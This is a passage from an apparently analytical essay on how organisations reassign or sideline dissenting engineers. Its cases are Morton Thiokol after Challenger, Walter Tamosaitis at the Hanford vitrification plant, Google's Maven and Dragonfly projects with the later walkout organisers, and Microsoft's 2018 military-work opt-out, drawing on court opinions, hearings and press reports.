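Charles Locke, the chief executive, explained the moves to the House science committee on 17 June. He said Thiokol had changed the duties of several hundred people to prepare for redesigning the joint. He also said the company had wanted McDonald to do important work with less direct contact with NASA because he had "spoken candidly, but harshly, about" the agency, and that it had similar concerns about Boisjoly. Locke denied that the company had meant to punish either man, apologised for remarks he had made to the press, and said the company should have been more sensitive to how the moves would look.

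The motive is believable, since a contractor about to rebuild a rocket with an angry customer has good reason to avoid quarrels. But Locke said that the company had moved McDonald because of how he spoke to the investigators. He did not claim that the timing was a coincidence or that another project needed McDonald's skills, so the only remaining dispute was whether the move counted as punishment.

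### What restoration repaired

By June, McDonald was directing a task force that Locke told the committee would lead the redesign. Boisjoly called the restoration superficial because, in his view, McDonald had only got his old job back, while the managers who had refused to face the joint's original faults directed the new design. Neither Locke nor Boisjoly was neutral, since Locke had contracts to protect and Boisjoly had a grievance. McDonald later became vice president of engineering, in charge of redesigning the motors. The shuttle flew again in September 1988 with the new joint, and the redesigned boosters remained in use until the programme ended in 2011. McDonald's testimony still seems to have hurt his career, because the company gave him less prominent work in the 1990s.

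Thiokol also restored Boisjoly's contact with NASA, but he remained a staff engineer, with no team and no control over the design. He wrote that at a meeting on 16 May, Locke made it sound as though he and McDonald were on probation. Some colleagues blamed them for damaging the company. Boisjoly went on sick leave on 21 July and never returned. From January 1987, he received disability pay at 60 per cent of his salary.

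The contrast between McDonald and Boisjoly suggests that reinstating engineers works better when they are also given authority. McDonald could influence the redesign through his position, whereas Boisjoly depended on the goodwill of people who resented him. But two careers are weak evidence, especially since McDonald was more senior to begin with and Boisjoly found even preparing for the June hearings almost unbearable.

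Boisjoly and McDonald were reinstated late in some of the technical work. Marshall finished its analysis of the accident without showing either man the final version. Boisjoly thought it played down the cold in favour of causes such as faulty assembly. McDonald had made a similar complaint at the May hearing, where he said that in Marshall's tests every seal had failed at 25°F and every one had held at 55°F and above. The commissioners partly made up for Marshall's omission by inviting both men to Washington to comment, and Boisjoly gave them 12 pages. He had less success with the redesign. He got a hearing for a seal proposed by a Houston company, but by his account management had already chosen the main design.

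Locke promised the House committee that any employee who disagreed with Thiokol's final design could tell NASA and an outside oversight committee directly, but he did not say that anyone would have to respond. Even so, a direct route to NASA's leaders might have stopped the launch. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. on launch day only that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that everyone now agreed. When Rogers asked whether knowing that nearly all the engineers were opposed would have changed his view, Lucas said he was certain it would. McDonald told the House committee that unwritten protocol discouraged him from going to the top launch officials, and that he had assumed Reinartz would inform them. NASA's current rules on dissenting opinions give staff a formal way to take such a disagreement higher.

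## Walter Tamosaitis and the Hanford nuclear waste plant, 2010 to 2015

The Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium for American nuclear weapons for more than forty years. This work left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks near the Columbia River, and some of the tanks have leaked. In 2001 the engineering company Bechtel National began building a plant to turn the waste into glass. In the summer of 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, who managed the project's research and technology group, objected that Bechtel was closing a safety question too early, and he lost his post within days. The project had formal processes for settling technical concerns, but federal investigators later found that staff seldom used them.

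The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the clean-up, hired Bechtel, and Bechtel hired URS, the subcontractor that employed Tamosaitis. Staff from Bechtel and URS worked in one hierarchy. Frank Russo of Bechtel directed the project, and Bill Gay of URS was one of the assistant managers under him. Russo therefore had the most power over Tamosaitis's work, even though they worked for different companies.

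### The mixing problem

The plant would separate the waste, mix it with glass-forming materials at high temperatures and pour it into steel containers to set. Before that, the waste would pass through pretreatment tanks, where its solid particles would sink if nothing kept them moving. Plutonium is heavy, and if enough of it settled at the bottom of a tank, it could start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. Settled sludge can also trap hydrogen, a flammable gas that the waste gives off continuously.

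The designers chose pulse jet mixers to keep the solids moving. These mixers draw waste up into a tube and blow it back into the tank with compressed air, and they have no moving parts inside the tank to wear out. This mattered because some parts of the plant had to run for forty years without maintenance. However, a mixer that proved too weak would be very hard to fix once the tank was radioactive.

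Tamosaitis had led a study of the project's technical problems. There were 28, according to *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014), Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The project had closed 27 by October 2009. The remaining one, called M3, concerned the mixing. It seemed likely to close on schedule until spring 2010, when outside engineers found a flaw in the tests meant to show that the mixers would work. Tamosaitis and several other engineers agreed and wanted more testing. He asked for an extension to September.

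Bechtel wanted to finish in June. Judge Korsmo explained for the Washington Court of Appeals in *Tamosaitis v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2014) that the Department had decided in April to make a fee of about $5 million depend on closing M3 by 30 June. Berzon gives the fee as $6 million. Bechtel also hoped that closing all the problems on time would persuade Congress to give the plant another $50 million.

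Under this deadline, a call for more tests was the only conclusion about the mixers that was certain to cost Bechtel the fee. Russo asked other professionals for contrary opinions and tried to get some of the dissenters to retract theirs. In an earlier project email quoted by Seattle Weekly, he wrote that the scientists "all hated it" when they heard that the science was ending, and that he would send home anyone on his team who was unwilling or unable to follow his direction.

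There was a case for moving on, because the old tanks were leaking and every delay to the plant kept waste in them longer. Bechtel had also taken advice from an outside body, the Consortium for Risk Evaluation with Stakeholder Participation (CRESP). On 30 June Bechtel declared M3 closed, and Russo congratulated the team by email.

### "Get him in your corporate office today"

On 1 July, Tamosaitis raised his concerns about the mixing and other open questions at a meeting of project managers. He brought a list of 50 environmental and safety points, which he also sent to Gay. He then emailed some of the consultants who had supported him, commenting on Russo's congratulations. According to Berzon, who took this background from Tamosaitis's complaint, he hoped the consultants would oppose the closure and publicise his concerns.

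One of his comments was about CRESP, and somebody forwarded it to the group. CRESP's director found it disparaging and said it misrepresented the group's position. Gregory Ashley, a Bechtel manager, then phoned Russo and asked him to remove Tamosaitis from the project.

The Department emailed Russo that Tamosaitis did not speak for it, and invited Russo to use the message "to accelerate staffing changes". Russo forwarded the email to Gay and added, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Gay replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. On 2 July, URS's operations manager took Tamosaitis's badge and phones and told him to leave the site immediately. The companies did not let him back into his office, and he lost books and other belongings he had kept there.

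Bechtel and URS denied that they had removed him for raising safety issues and said his departure had been planned for months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Senator Offers Support to WTP Whistleblower* (2014). The Department's email gives this some support, because its reference to accelerating the change suggests that one was already planned. But a planned departure does not explain why he had to leave within a day and without his books.

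CRESP's complaint better explains the hurry. A manager could reasonably reprimand someone for misstating an adviser's views, and Korsmo's opinion attributes the reassignment to growing professional disagreements and "souring interpersonal relationships". However, the email that offended CRESP was also part of Tamosaitis's objection to the closure, so it is hard to separate how he behaved from what he was saying. In most disputes about reassignment, the objector has to infer the motive from the timing, but in this case the managers emailed each other about why they wanted Tamosaitis gone, and those emails were about what he had been telling people.

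### Three years in another office

URS moved Tamosaitis to a basement office in one of its buildings away from the site, where he supervised nobody. At the plant he had supervised a $500 million programme involving 15 to 50 employees. His lawyer said he had no meaningful work for 15 months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015).

URS had not dismissed him or cut his pay, and it offered him other jobs. All of them required him to move, and he did not want the main one, which was abroad, because he had family ties in the United States. A federal trial judge accepted that URS had treated him tolerably well, noting that he still received bonuses and had since been given other meaningful assignments.

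In early 2013 URS told Tamosaitis that he would receive no incentive pay, for the first time in his career there, but that it would be restored if he found work on another URS contract. The company dismissed him in October 2013. URS said the dismissal was part of layoffs prompted by budget problems, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014).

Tamosaitis had no assignment because URS had taken him off the plant. Budgets may well have been tight, and someone without an assignment is an obvious candidate for a layoff. So a reassignment can lead, years later, to a dismissal that looks ordinary, because the employer can truthfully say that it has no work for the person.

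### The safety board's investigation

Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that investigates dangers at the Department's nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The Board's staff interviewed 45 witnesses, examined more than 30,000 pages of documents, and took sworn testimony in closed hearings. The investigation led the Board to issue Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011).

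The board examined how people at the plant treated safety concerns, without trying to decide whether the companies had retaliated against Tamosaitis. It concluded that managers at both the Department and its contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially when it affected the budget or the schedule. Staff firmly believed that someone who persisted in a disagreement could be removed or reassigned. Many saw Tamosaitis's isolation in the basement as "a constant reminder" of what happened to people who raised costly problems.

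The evidence of a chilling effect is better here than for the Bradley tests or Morton Thiokol, because investigators questioned Tamosaitis's colleagues. A senior safety expert testified to feeling next in line for removal after refusing to accept technically unsound positions, and a senior Department official confirmed under oath that the worry was justified. The board also found that URS's human resources staff had cared only about removing Tamosaitis quickly and had not considered how it would affect everyone else.

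One of the board's main examples, which did not involve Tamosaitis, concerned how quickly airborne particles settle on the ground. Analysts use this speed to estimate how much radiation an accident could spread beyond the site. The Department required them to assume 1.0 centimetre per second, but in July 2009 a Bechtel study found that the correct figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3. Slower settling leaves more material in the air to reach the public, so the official figure made accidents look less dangerous.

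Two senior Department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study. An expert witness at a public hearing in October 2010 would not defend the official figure, and the Department's most senior line managers reprimanded the witness afterwards. An independent consultant hired that autumn arrived at the same range as Bechtel's study had. The Department then decided it needed a more cautious default.

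The board did find that the project already knew about the technical issues in Tamosaitis's letter and was tracking them. This finding helped the companies, because it makes it harder to argue that anyone reassigned him in order to hide a discovery. But an issue can stay on a tracking list for years without anyone resolving it, and Tamosaitis complained that Bechtel had declared one of these issues closed before the evidence was good enough.

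The board made three recommendations to the Secretary of Energy:

- take direct control of improving the plant's safety culture
- find out whether other sites had the same weaknesses
- review Tamosaitis's removal and current treatment in a non-adversarial way, including their effect on other staff

### The Department's answer

The Department at first disputed some of the findings, although its reply of 30 June 2011 supported the aims of the recommendations. On 22 June, it had asked the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for its non-public investigative files so that it could assess the recommendation, according to the list of letters in the board's *Rec. 2011-1 Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*.

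The Department of Energy could cite staff interviews from 2010, in which its health and safety office found that most staff felt comfortable raising concerns, although some feared retaliation. The board gave little weight to the majority's answers because managers had escorted staff to the interviews.

The Department replied again on 19 September and issued an implementation plan on 27 December, according to its *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. In 2012 its health and safety office repeated the survey, this time with outside experts. Bill Eckroade, a senior official there, described the results at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site* (2014). Most staff still thought that safety was a high priority, but a significant number of both federal and contractor employees were reluctant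 to raise concerns. The Department had come much closer to the board's view, and Eckroade said the outside experts had helped the office learn things it had missed in 2010.

The Department of Energy also appointed new leaders at the plant, trained more than 1,800 senior staff across its sites and revised Bechtel's performance plan to put more emphasis on quality and safety culture. The revised plan may have mattered more than the training, because it addressed the kind of incentive that had led Bechtel to oppose further testing in June 2010. On 20 September 2013 Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and his deputy signed a memorandum committing the Department to a workplace where employees could raise problems, and about two weeks later URS laid Tamosaitis off.

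Senator Ron Wyden told Moniz that the layoff could hardly do anything but discourage other employees, ExchangeMonitor reported in *Senators Question Layoff of Former WTP Exec. Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2014). The board nevertheless closed Recommendation 2011-1 on 30 July 2019. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) quotes the board's chairman telling the Energy Secretary that the Department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes" of the board's concerns.

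### What became of the mixing question

The project's criticality analysis assumed that no particle of plutonium dioxide in the waste would be larger than 10 microns (a hundredth of a millimetre). In August 2010, soon after Bechtel declared M3 closed, the project received a report, based on historical records, which found that this assumption was not cautious enough. Larger particles sink faster, so the finding was also relevant to how vigorously the mixers would have to stir the waste.

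No one read the report until February 2011. Staff who then reviewed it initially concluded that they might now have to treat a criticality accident in the plant as credible. The contractor running Hanford's waste tanks stopped activities involving the tanks concerned. This suggests that the project lacked facts it needed when it closed M3, although it did not prove that the mixers would fail. The report was not Tamosaitis's work.

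Construction of the plant's pretreatment building, which was to hold the disputed tanks, stopped in 2012. ENR, a construction industry magazine, credits Tamosaitis with convincing federal officials that the plant had major flaws in its design and construction. That slightly overstates his role, since other engineers had raised many of the same issues. In August 2015, AP's *Hanford Whistleblower Settles For $4.1 Million* still described construction as stalled.

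At the Senate hearing in March 2014, Senator Claire McCaskill asked whether Tamosaitis's technical concerns had been properly heard. He had circulated a list of them nearly four years earlier. Matt Moury, a Department official, said the Department had asked Bechtel for a consolidated list of the issues that Tamosaitis and another objector had raised, and would judge them on their merits once it had the list. Michael Graham of Bechtel said the company was tracking every issue "to closure", but he could not tell her whether it had resolved any of them.

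McCaskill also asked who now held Tamosaitis's old job, and neither Department witness knew. She suggested asking his successor about the same concerns, which would have been an easy way to judge them apart from the man who raised them. If the successor shared them, nobody could have dismissed them as one difficult man's grievance. If not, the Department would at least have had a second opinion, with reasons. In 2019 the Department did not expect to start treating high-level waste until 2036, so operating the plant could not settle the argument about the mixers for many years.

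### Who moved him?

Tamosaitis complained to the Department of Labor on 30 July 2010 and later sued in state and federal court. Judges initially dismissed his claims against the Department of Energy, Bechtel and URS, which had each contributed to his removal.

| Organisation | Part in the removal | Ground for dismissal | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Set the fee condition; one of its emails invited Russo to speed up staffing changes | He sued less than a year after adding it to his Labor Department complaint | Dismissal upheld |
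| Bechtel | Asked URS to remove him | He had lost no pay through the move | Dismissal upheld |
| URS | Carried out the removal | Bechtel was solely responsible, and URS still employed him | Dismissal reversed |

The state case against Bechtel shows that a transfer on full pay can help protect a customer from liability. Tamosaitis accused Bechtel of interfering with his employment by URS. Korsmo's court held that such a claim requires a financial loss. Tamosaitis described depression, anxiety and damage to his reputation, but these were not enough without lost earnings. When URS later withheld his incentive pay, he asked the court to reopen the case, and it refused. Korsmo also doubted that Tamosaitis could prove other parts of the claim.

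In the federal case, URS argued that it had no choice because its contract let its customer, Bechtel, demand the removal of any worker Bechtel considered "incompetent, careless or otherwise objectionable". Berzon replied that "otherwise objectionable", coming after the other two terms, most naturally refers to the quality of someone's work, and nobody had called Tamosaitis incompetent or careless. If the phrase covered any reason, Bechtel could have used it to remove workers for being women or disabled.

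Gay's testimony weakened URS's argument further. He acknowledged that if Bechtel had told him to transfer a woman and he knew the motive was sexual, he would not have complied immediately and would have protested to his head office. A jury could infer from this that URS had some control over who worked at Hanford and had chosen not to use it.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 7 November 2014 that an employer cannot excuse a retaliatory transfer by saying it was pleasing a customer, if it knew the customer's motive. URS could be liable even if it bore Tamosaitis no ill will, because his objection only had to have contributed to the transfer. The judges also held that he was entitled to a jury trial.

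The Ninth Circuit decided only that Tamosaitis had enough evidence for a trial, not that URS had retaliated against him. Berzon's opinion originally said that URS had "stipulated", or formally agreed, that he suffered retaliation. *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015), the amended version issued that March, changed the word to "assumed". URS had accepted the point for the sake of argument while denying that it was the responsible party.

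Tamosaitis settled for $4.1 million on 12 August 2015, almost a year before the trial date, so no jury heard the case. The Los Angeles Times (2015) called this one of the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the Department's nuclear clean-up programme. Global Construction Review noted that URS, by then part of the engineering company AECOM, admitted no liability. The settlement did not require anyone to say whether Tamosaitis had been right about the mixing.

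The layers of contractors also made it unclear who was responsible in the case of Donna Busche, the other objector McCaskill asked about. Busche managed environmental and nuclear safety at the plant for URS, which dismissed her in February 2014. URS said it dismissed her for her conduct, after other employees complained, and not for raising safety concerns. Bechtel's Graham told the senators that URS alone had made the decision, whereas in Tamosaitis's case URS had said it could not refuse Bechtel. Moury said the Department had not been asked to approve Busche's dismissal and had not approved it.

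Taxpayers covered much of the cost of these disputes. The Department paid Bechtel's costs plus a fee, and it could also reimburse contractors' legal expenses. Nartker (2014), in *URS May Seek Up to $650,000 From DOE for Executive Testimony*, reported that companies had already received more than $3 million for legal costs over Hanford whistleblowers. Moury noted that a Department contracting officer had to approve any reimbursement after a settlement. Even so, a contractor that expects its customer to pay its legal costs has less reason to settle early or to refuse the customer's request.

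The law firm Pillsbury advised employers that, after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, acting solely at a customer's direction was no defence under the nuclear whistleblower law. This gives subcontractors a good reason to refuse such requests. The risk to the customer is less clear. Tamosaitis had dropped Bechtel, the company that asked for his removal, from his Labor Department complaint to sue it in state court, so the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the federal law applied to Bechtel.

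## Google's Maven and Dragonfly projects, 2018: secrecy and the bypassing of reviewers

Hanford began as a site of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Most of the project's workers did not know exactly what their plant was making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else", a rule quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. This secrecy also limited dissent, because few people knew there was a bomb to object to. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which opposed using the bomb on Japan before Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Groves insisted that the petition go through official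 channels. It passed from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols and finally to Groves, who did not send it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor President Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Groves had good reasons for secrecy. Soviet agents obtained information from the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and Klaus Fuchs passed them technical knowledge of the bomb from Los Alamos. Investigators opened more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). A person who knows only one part of a project can give away only that part, whether carelessly or deliberately. But the rule also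 hindered the work. Szilard told Congress after the war that scientists could have realised 18 months earlier how to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but the necessary facts "were in a different compartment".

In 2017, Google began work on Maven, a military contract, and Dragonfly, a search engine for China. Most of its staff heard about the projects only much later.

### Maven and the nine engineers

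Under Project Maven, Google supplied the Pentagon with artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. Most staff outside Google's cloud division learned of the contract in February 2018, five months after the company had signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran the division, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Later reports showed that Google expected $15 million, possibly rising to $250 million. Greene admitted in June that she had not always had accurate information. She had put off correcting the figure because she expected the correction to leak and lead to more press coverage.

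More than 4,000 employees, about 5 per cent of the full-time workforce, signed a petition against Maven, and some resigned. Nine engineers in the cloud division had also refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Cloud companies usually store many customers' data on shared machines, but security agencies often want their own hardware. Amazon and Microsoft already had government clouds with this separation and were certified to hold classified data. Without something similar, Google might struggle to win parts of a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion.

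The air gap was meant to help Google win more military contracts, and the engineers did not think the company should help the government wage war. After listening to them, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one person Bloomberg News interviewed. Another person said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Current and former employees said the engineers' refusal helped set off the wider protests.

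If only one of the nine engineers had refused to build the air gap, a manager could have moved that person to a civilian product, and the other eight would have built it. Because all nine refused, moving them would have given them what they wanted and left the air gap without its team.

Bloomberg News pointed out that the feature the nine refused to build was not very difficult and that Google could easily have found others to build it. But Google needed their skills at that moment because it was trying to catch up with rivals that already had the certificates. The nine were also influential, and managers looking for replacements would have had to explain the vacancies to colleagues, many of whom also opposed Maven. This timing and influence probably gave the refusal more force than rare expertise did. Far more people signed the petition, but signing it did not stop anyone's work.

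In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the Maven contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. This came fairly close to resolving the dispute, since people with authority had made a decision and put a rule in writing. But the rule was narrower than the engineers' objection, because it still allowed Google to sell other services to the military. It was also unclear whether Google had abandoned the air gap or still planned to build it over their objections.

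### Who knew about Dragonfly

Google had run a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. It withdrew after the Chinese government tried to restrict speech and hack activists' email accounts. In 2016 a few executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a return, and engineers started on a prototype early in 2017. The new search engine, Dragonfly, would block thousands of words and phrases, such as "human rights" and "student protest". It would also link each person's searches to a phone number and track their location.

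Most of what outsiders know about Dragonfly comes from one news outlet. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) drew on four people who had worked on the project. Three were still at Google and spoke anonymously. The fourth was Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had left in 2017 after 14 years at the company.

Google told only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff about Dragonfly. Some heard that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project. Zunger said that even within the project, managers discouraged teams from talking to each other, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China. Dragonfly teams were not allowed to raise the project directly with Pichai, the company's founders or its head lawyer. Two sources said leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took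 no notes at high-level meetings.

### Zunger's privacy review

Google's legal, privacy and security staff normally review every new product before launch. Zunger took on Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. At one of the first meetings, executives revealed that the system would depend on a Chinese partner whose data centres would probably be in Beijing or Shanghai, where the authorities could easily access users' search records. Zunger warned that the police might question or detain users for looking up banned information. According to all four sources, Beaumont did not consider this risk serious enough to change the plan.

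Zunger said Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality. The reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break into the system, whether users would control their own data and whether users might accidentally reveal things about themselves. Zunger said that when Beaumont heard this, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Three other sources supported Zunger's description of Beaumont's attitude. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment.

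The privacy and security teams, six to eight people in all, went ahead and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to act as part of the state's policing and surveillance system. Google could challenge a government's request for data in court or tell users about it in Europe or North America, but doing so in China would be difficult or impossible.

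Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was postponed several times. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team. He believed someone had left them out on purpose. He had already decided to join a start-up, though he said he would probably have resigned over Dragonfly otherwise. He does not know what happened to the report.

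Zunger could keep the review and finish it but still have no influence on the decision, because the leaders who could have acted on his review met without him.

Privacy staff may have missed other problems because colleagues misinformed them. They approved parts of Dragonfly's code after hearing that it involved no user data, according to sources in The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). When the project became public, they looked at the code again and felt the engineers had deliberately misled them.

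### Poulson's resignation

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google, had never worked on Dragonfly and learned about it when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Afterward, an employee who had worked on the project wrote on an internal forum that it was as bad as the leak suggested. Poulson recalled in an essay for The Intercept (2018) that this employee had asked to leave Dragonfly and that another had quit the company over it.

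Poulson asked his managers for an explanation. When a company-wide meeting produced no real answer, he resigned and sent his six-page objection to the rest of the company. His last day was 31 August. The evening before, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, met him and argued that the company would censor only a small number of queries. Dean also compared Chinese surveillance with the secret warrants that American courts issue for foreign intelligence. Poulson thought these were poor arguments, but they did address the merits of his objection.

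He told The Intercept (2018) that he was one of about five people to resign over the project. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for an ombudsman, a say in such decisions and a clear process for making them. They also wanted to know what they were building. Managers shut off access to documents about Dragonfly, according to the same article. After leaks from a staff meeting, Google also stopped remote workers from watching these meetings on their own computers.

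Poulson took his objection to the Senate, and the Commerce Committee printed his letter in the record of its September hearing, *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025). Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, testified there nearly two months after Dragonfly became public. By Poulson's account, Enright said he was "not clear on the contours" of the project, which suggests that he either did not know what it covered or would not say.

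### Google's replies

Google (2018) called Dragonfly an exploratory project and said that many privacy and security engineers had advised on it, as they always do. Its spokesperson called privacy reviews "non-negotiable" and said that no product could launch without a full, final review, a stage Dragonfly had never reached.

Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy at Google, said her experience of working on Dragonfly had been positive. "I saw no sidelining whatsoever," she wrote in a tweet quoted by MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, also denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, pointed out that Sengupta had not mentioned his own leading role in the project.

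Google's statement does not contradict most of Zunger's account. Managers could have consulted engineers and still left them out of the meeting with Pichai, and the final review might not have happened yet. Adkins's denial is harder to reconcile with that account. But teams on the project could not freely compare notes, so Adkins and Zunger might both have been honestly describing what they saw. They may also have been describing different periods, since Zunger left in 2017.

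The promise of a final review offers limited reassurance. In July 2018 Google's search chief told the Dragonfly engineers to get the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and staff had heard that it might launch between January and April 2019. A review just before launch can still catch a bug or a careless privacy setting, but that would have been a bad time to learn that the whole plan depended on giving a Chinese partner access to people's searches.

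### How secrecy stops an objection from forming

Engineers need to know what a project is for before they can object to it. Poulson worked on improving search results in many languages, and Google could have used his work in Dragonfly without telling him. An engineer who doesn't know about such a use has no reason to object, because better search results in Mandarin are harmless in themselves.

An engineer who knows about the project may still see only a harmless-looking part of it. The privacy staff who approved Dragonfly's code could not object to it collecting user data because they had heard that it collected none. Such a review can be worse than no review, since managers can later point to the approval.

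People often need to compare what they know before they can turn a vague worry into an objection. Suppose one engineer is compiling a list of banned phrases while another is linking searches to phone numbers. Together they might realise that the police could identify someone who looked up a banned phrase. If they work on separate teams that aren't supposed to talk, each may assume somebody else has considered the risk.

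Finally, an employee who identifies a problem has to reach someone who can change the plan. Dragonfly staff could not go directly to Pichai or the founders, and taking an objection to Beaumont meant criticising his own plan. Zunger got further than most because his job was to write down the problems, but even he missed the meeting.

A company that controls information this tightly seldom needs to reassign an objector, because few employees learn enough to object. Those who don't object can't claim retaliation for objecting, and there is no transfer order whose timing can be checked, no successor to assess and no change of duties to explain.

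Groves's rule does not justify what Zunger described, because privacy reviewers need to know what data a product collects to do their job. Google had ordinary reasons to keep its plans from competitors and the press, especially while it was negotiating with the Chinese government. Those reasons might justify telling only a few hundred staff, but they don't explain why the reviewers were excluded. One anonymous employee offered a different explanation, that the leaders' "biggest fear" was internal opposition slowing the project down.

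### Whittaker and Stapleton's new roles

Secrecy is not much use against employees who already know what they object to and have begun to organise. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google staff walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* that two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, alleged in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them.

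Whittaker worked on AI ethics at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, an outside research organisation. That month Google had dissolved its AI ethics council after staff objected to one of the members. Whittaker wrote that the company then told her that her role would change dramatically and that she could stay only if she gave up her AI ethics work at both Google and the institute.

Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, had been at Google for almost 12 years. She wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people reporting to her. She said that complaining to human resources and her vice president made things worse. Her manager ignored her, other people got her work, and someone told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

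Google denied retaliating against Whittaker or Stapleton, saying it commonly reassigned employees and teams as business needs changed. MacSurfer reported Stapleton as saying that executives also emailed thousands of her colleagues to say there had never been a demotion. Google told Fortune (2019) that staff could report concerns through several channels, including anonymously, and that it investigated every allegation of retaliation. About 10,000 employees watched a meeting that Whittaker and Stapleton held to discuss the issue.

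Google's general point about reassignments is true of any large company, but Google did not say publicly which business need had affected either woman's job. Google reversed the change to Stapleton's job, which suggests that it could manage without the change, although a company might also back down to avoid a lawsuit. Whittaker's allegation is closer to the reassignments at Morton Thiokol and Hanford, because her new role would have taken her away from the subject she was pressing the company about. The timing does not prove a motive in either woman's case.

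People knew who the walkout's organisers were, which may also have mattered. The nine cloud engineers had refused as a group, and the employees who told Bloomberg News about them would not name them. Thousands of people joined the walkout, but a manager could change Whittaker's or Stapleton's job without changing anyone else's.

### Why the two projects ended

Google's work on Maven ended when its contract with the Pentagon expired. The protests had given Google a reason not to renew, and letting the contract expire allowed it to stop without breaking the agreement.

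Dragonfly stalled over its use of search data from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The site sent its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's largest search engine, and Dragonfly engineers had been collecting those searches to see which results the Chinese authorities would block. Google's rules required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis, but they found out about it from the press in August 2018, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

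The privacy team confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers tried Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these were too different from the original data to help much. By December Google had moved several groups of engineers to projects for other countries, including India and Brazil. The people reassigned were those building Dragonfly, not those who had objected to it. Two sources said this had effectively ended the work. Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch the search engine "right now", but would not rule it out.

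The privacy team already had authority over search data, which is why it succeeded where 1,400 signatures had not. It lacked the facts it needed to use that authority until August, when it got them from a leak. The team was not the only obstacle to Dragonfly. Senators from both parties had criticised the project, Vice President Mike Pence had demanded that Google end it, and Dragonfly staff had heard that the trade war between the United States and China was the main barrier to a launch.

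The decision about 265.com also did not resolve Zunger's objection, because it settled which searches the engineers could study but not whether Google should build a system that could help the police find people who looked up banned subjects. The Maven protesters at least got a published rule against weapons work, though it left Google free to sell to the armed forces. By 2026 the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified systems for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026).

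## Letting staff decline military work: Microsoft in 2018 and Google DeepMind in 2026

In October 2018, four months after Google said it would not renew its Maven contract, Microsoft's leaders told staff that the company would keep working for the US military. Microsoft had recently bid to rebuild the Defense Department's computing systems. Its president, Brad Smith, explained the decision in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He expected some employees to disagree and said they could look for other work inside the company, with help from human resources.

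This was a weak opt-out. Smith wrote that Microsoft supported "talent mobility", as it always had, for anyone who wanted to change teams for any reason. He was referring people to the ordinary internal job market. He did not promise that a suitable post would be open, that it would pay the same or that a manager would release someone in the middle of a project. One advantage of the informality was that an engineer could leave a military project without declaring an objection to anyone.

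Smith also argued that Microsoft itself should not leave military work. AI was raising new questions about weapons that could act on their own, and he thought governments would handle those questions badly if the people who knew most about the technology stopped taking part in the discussion. In Hirschman's terms, Smith wanted Microsoft to use voice, by staying involved and arguing its views, though he offered its employees exit from military projects. But an engineer with doubts about an army project could apply the same reasoning and decide to stay and argue.

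### The HoloLens letter

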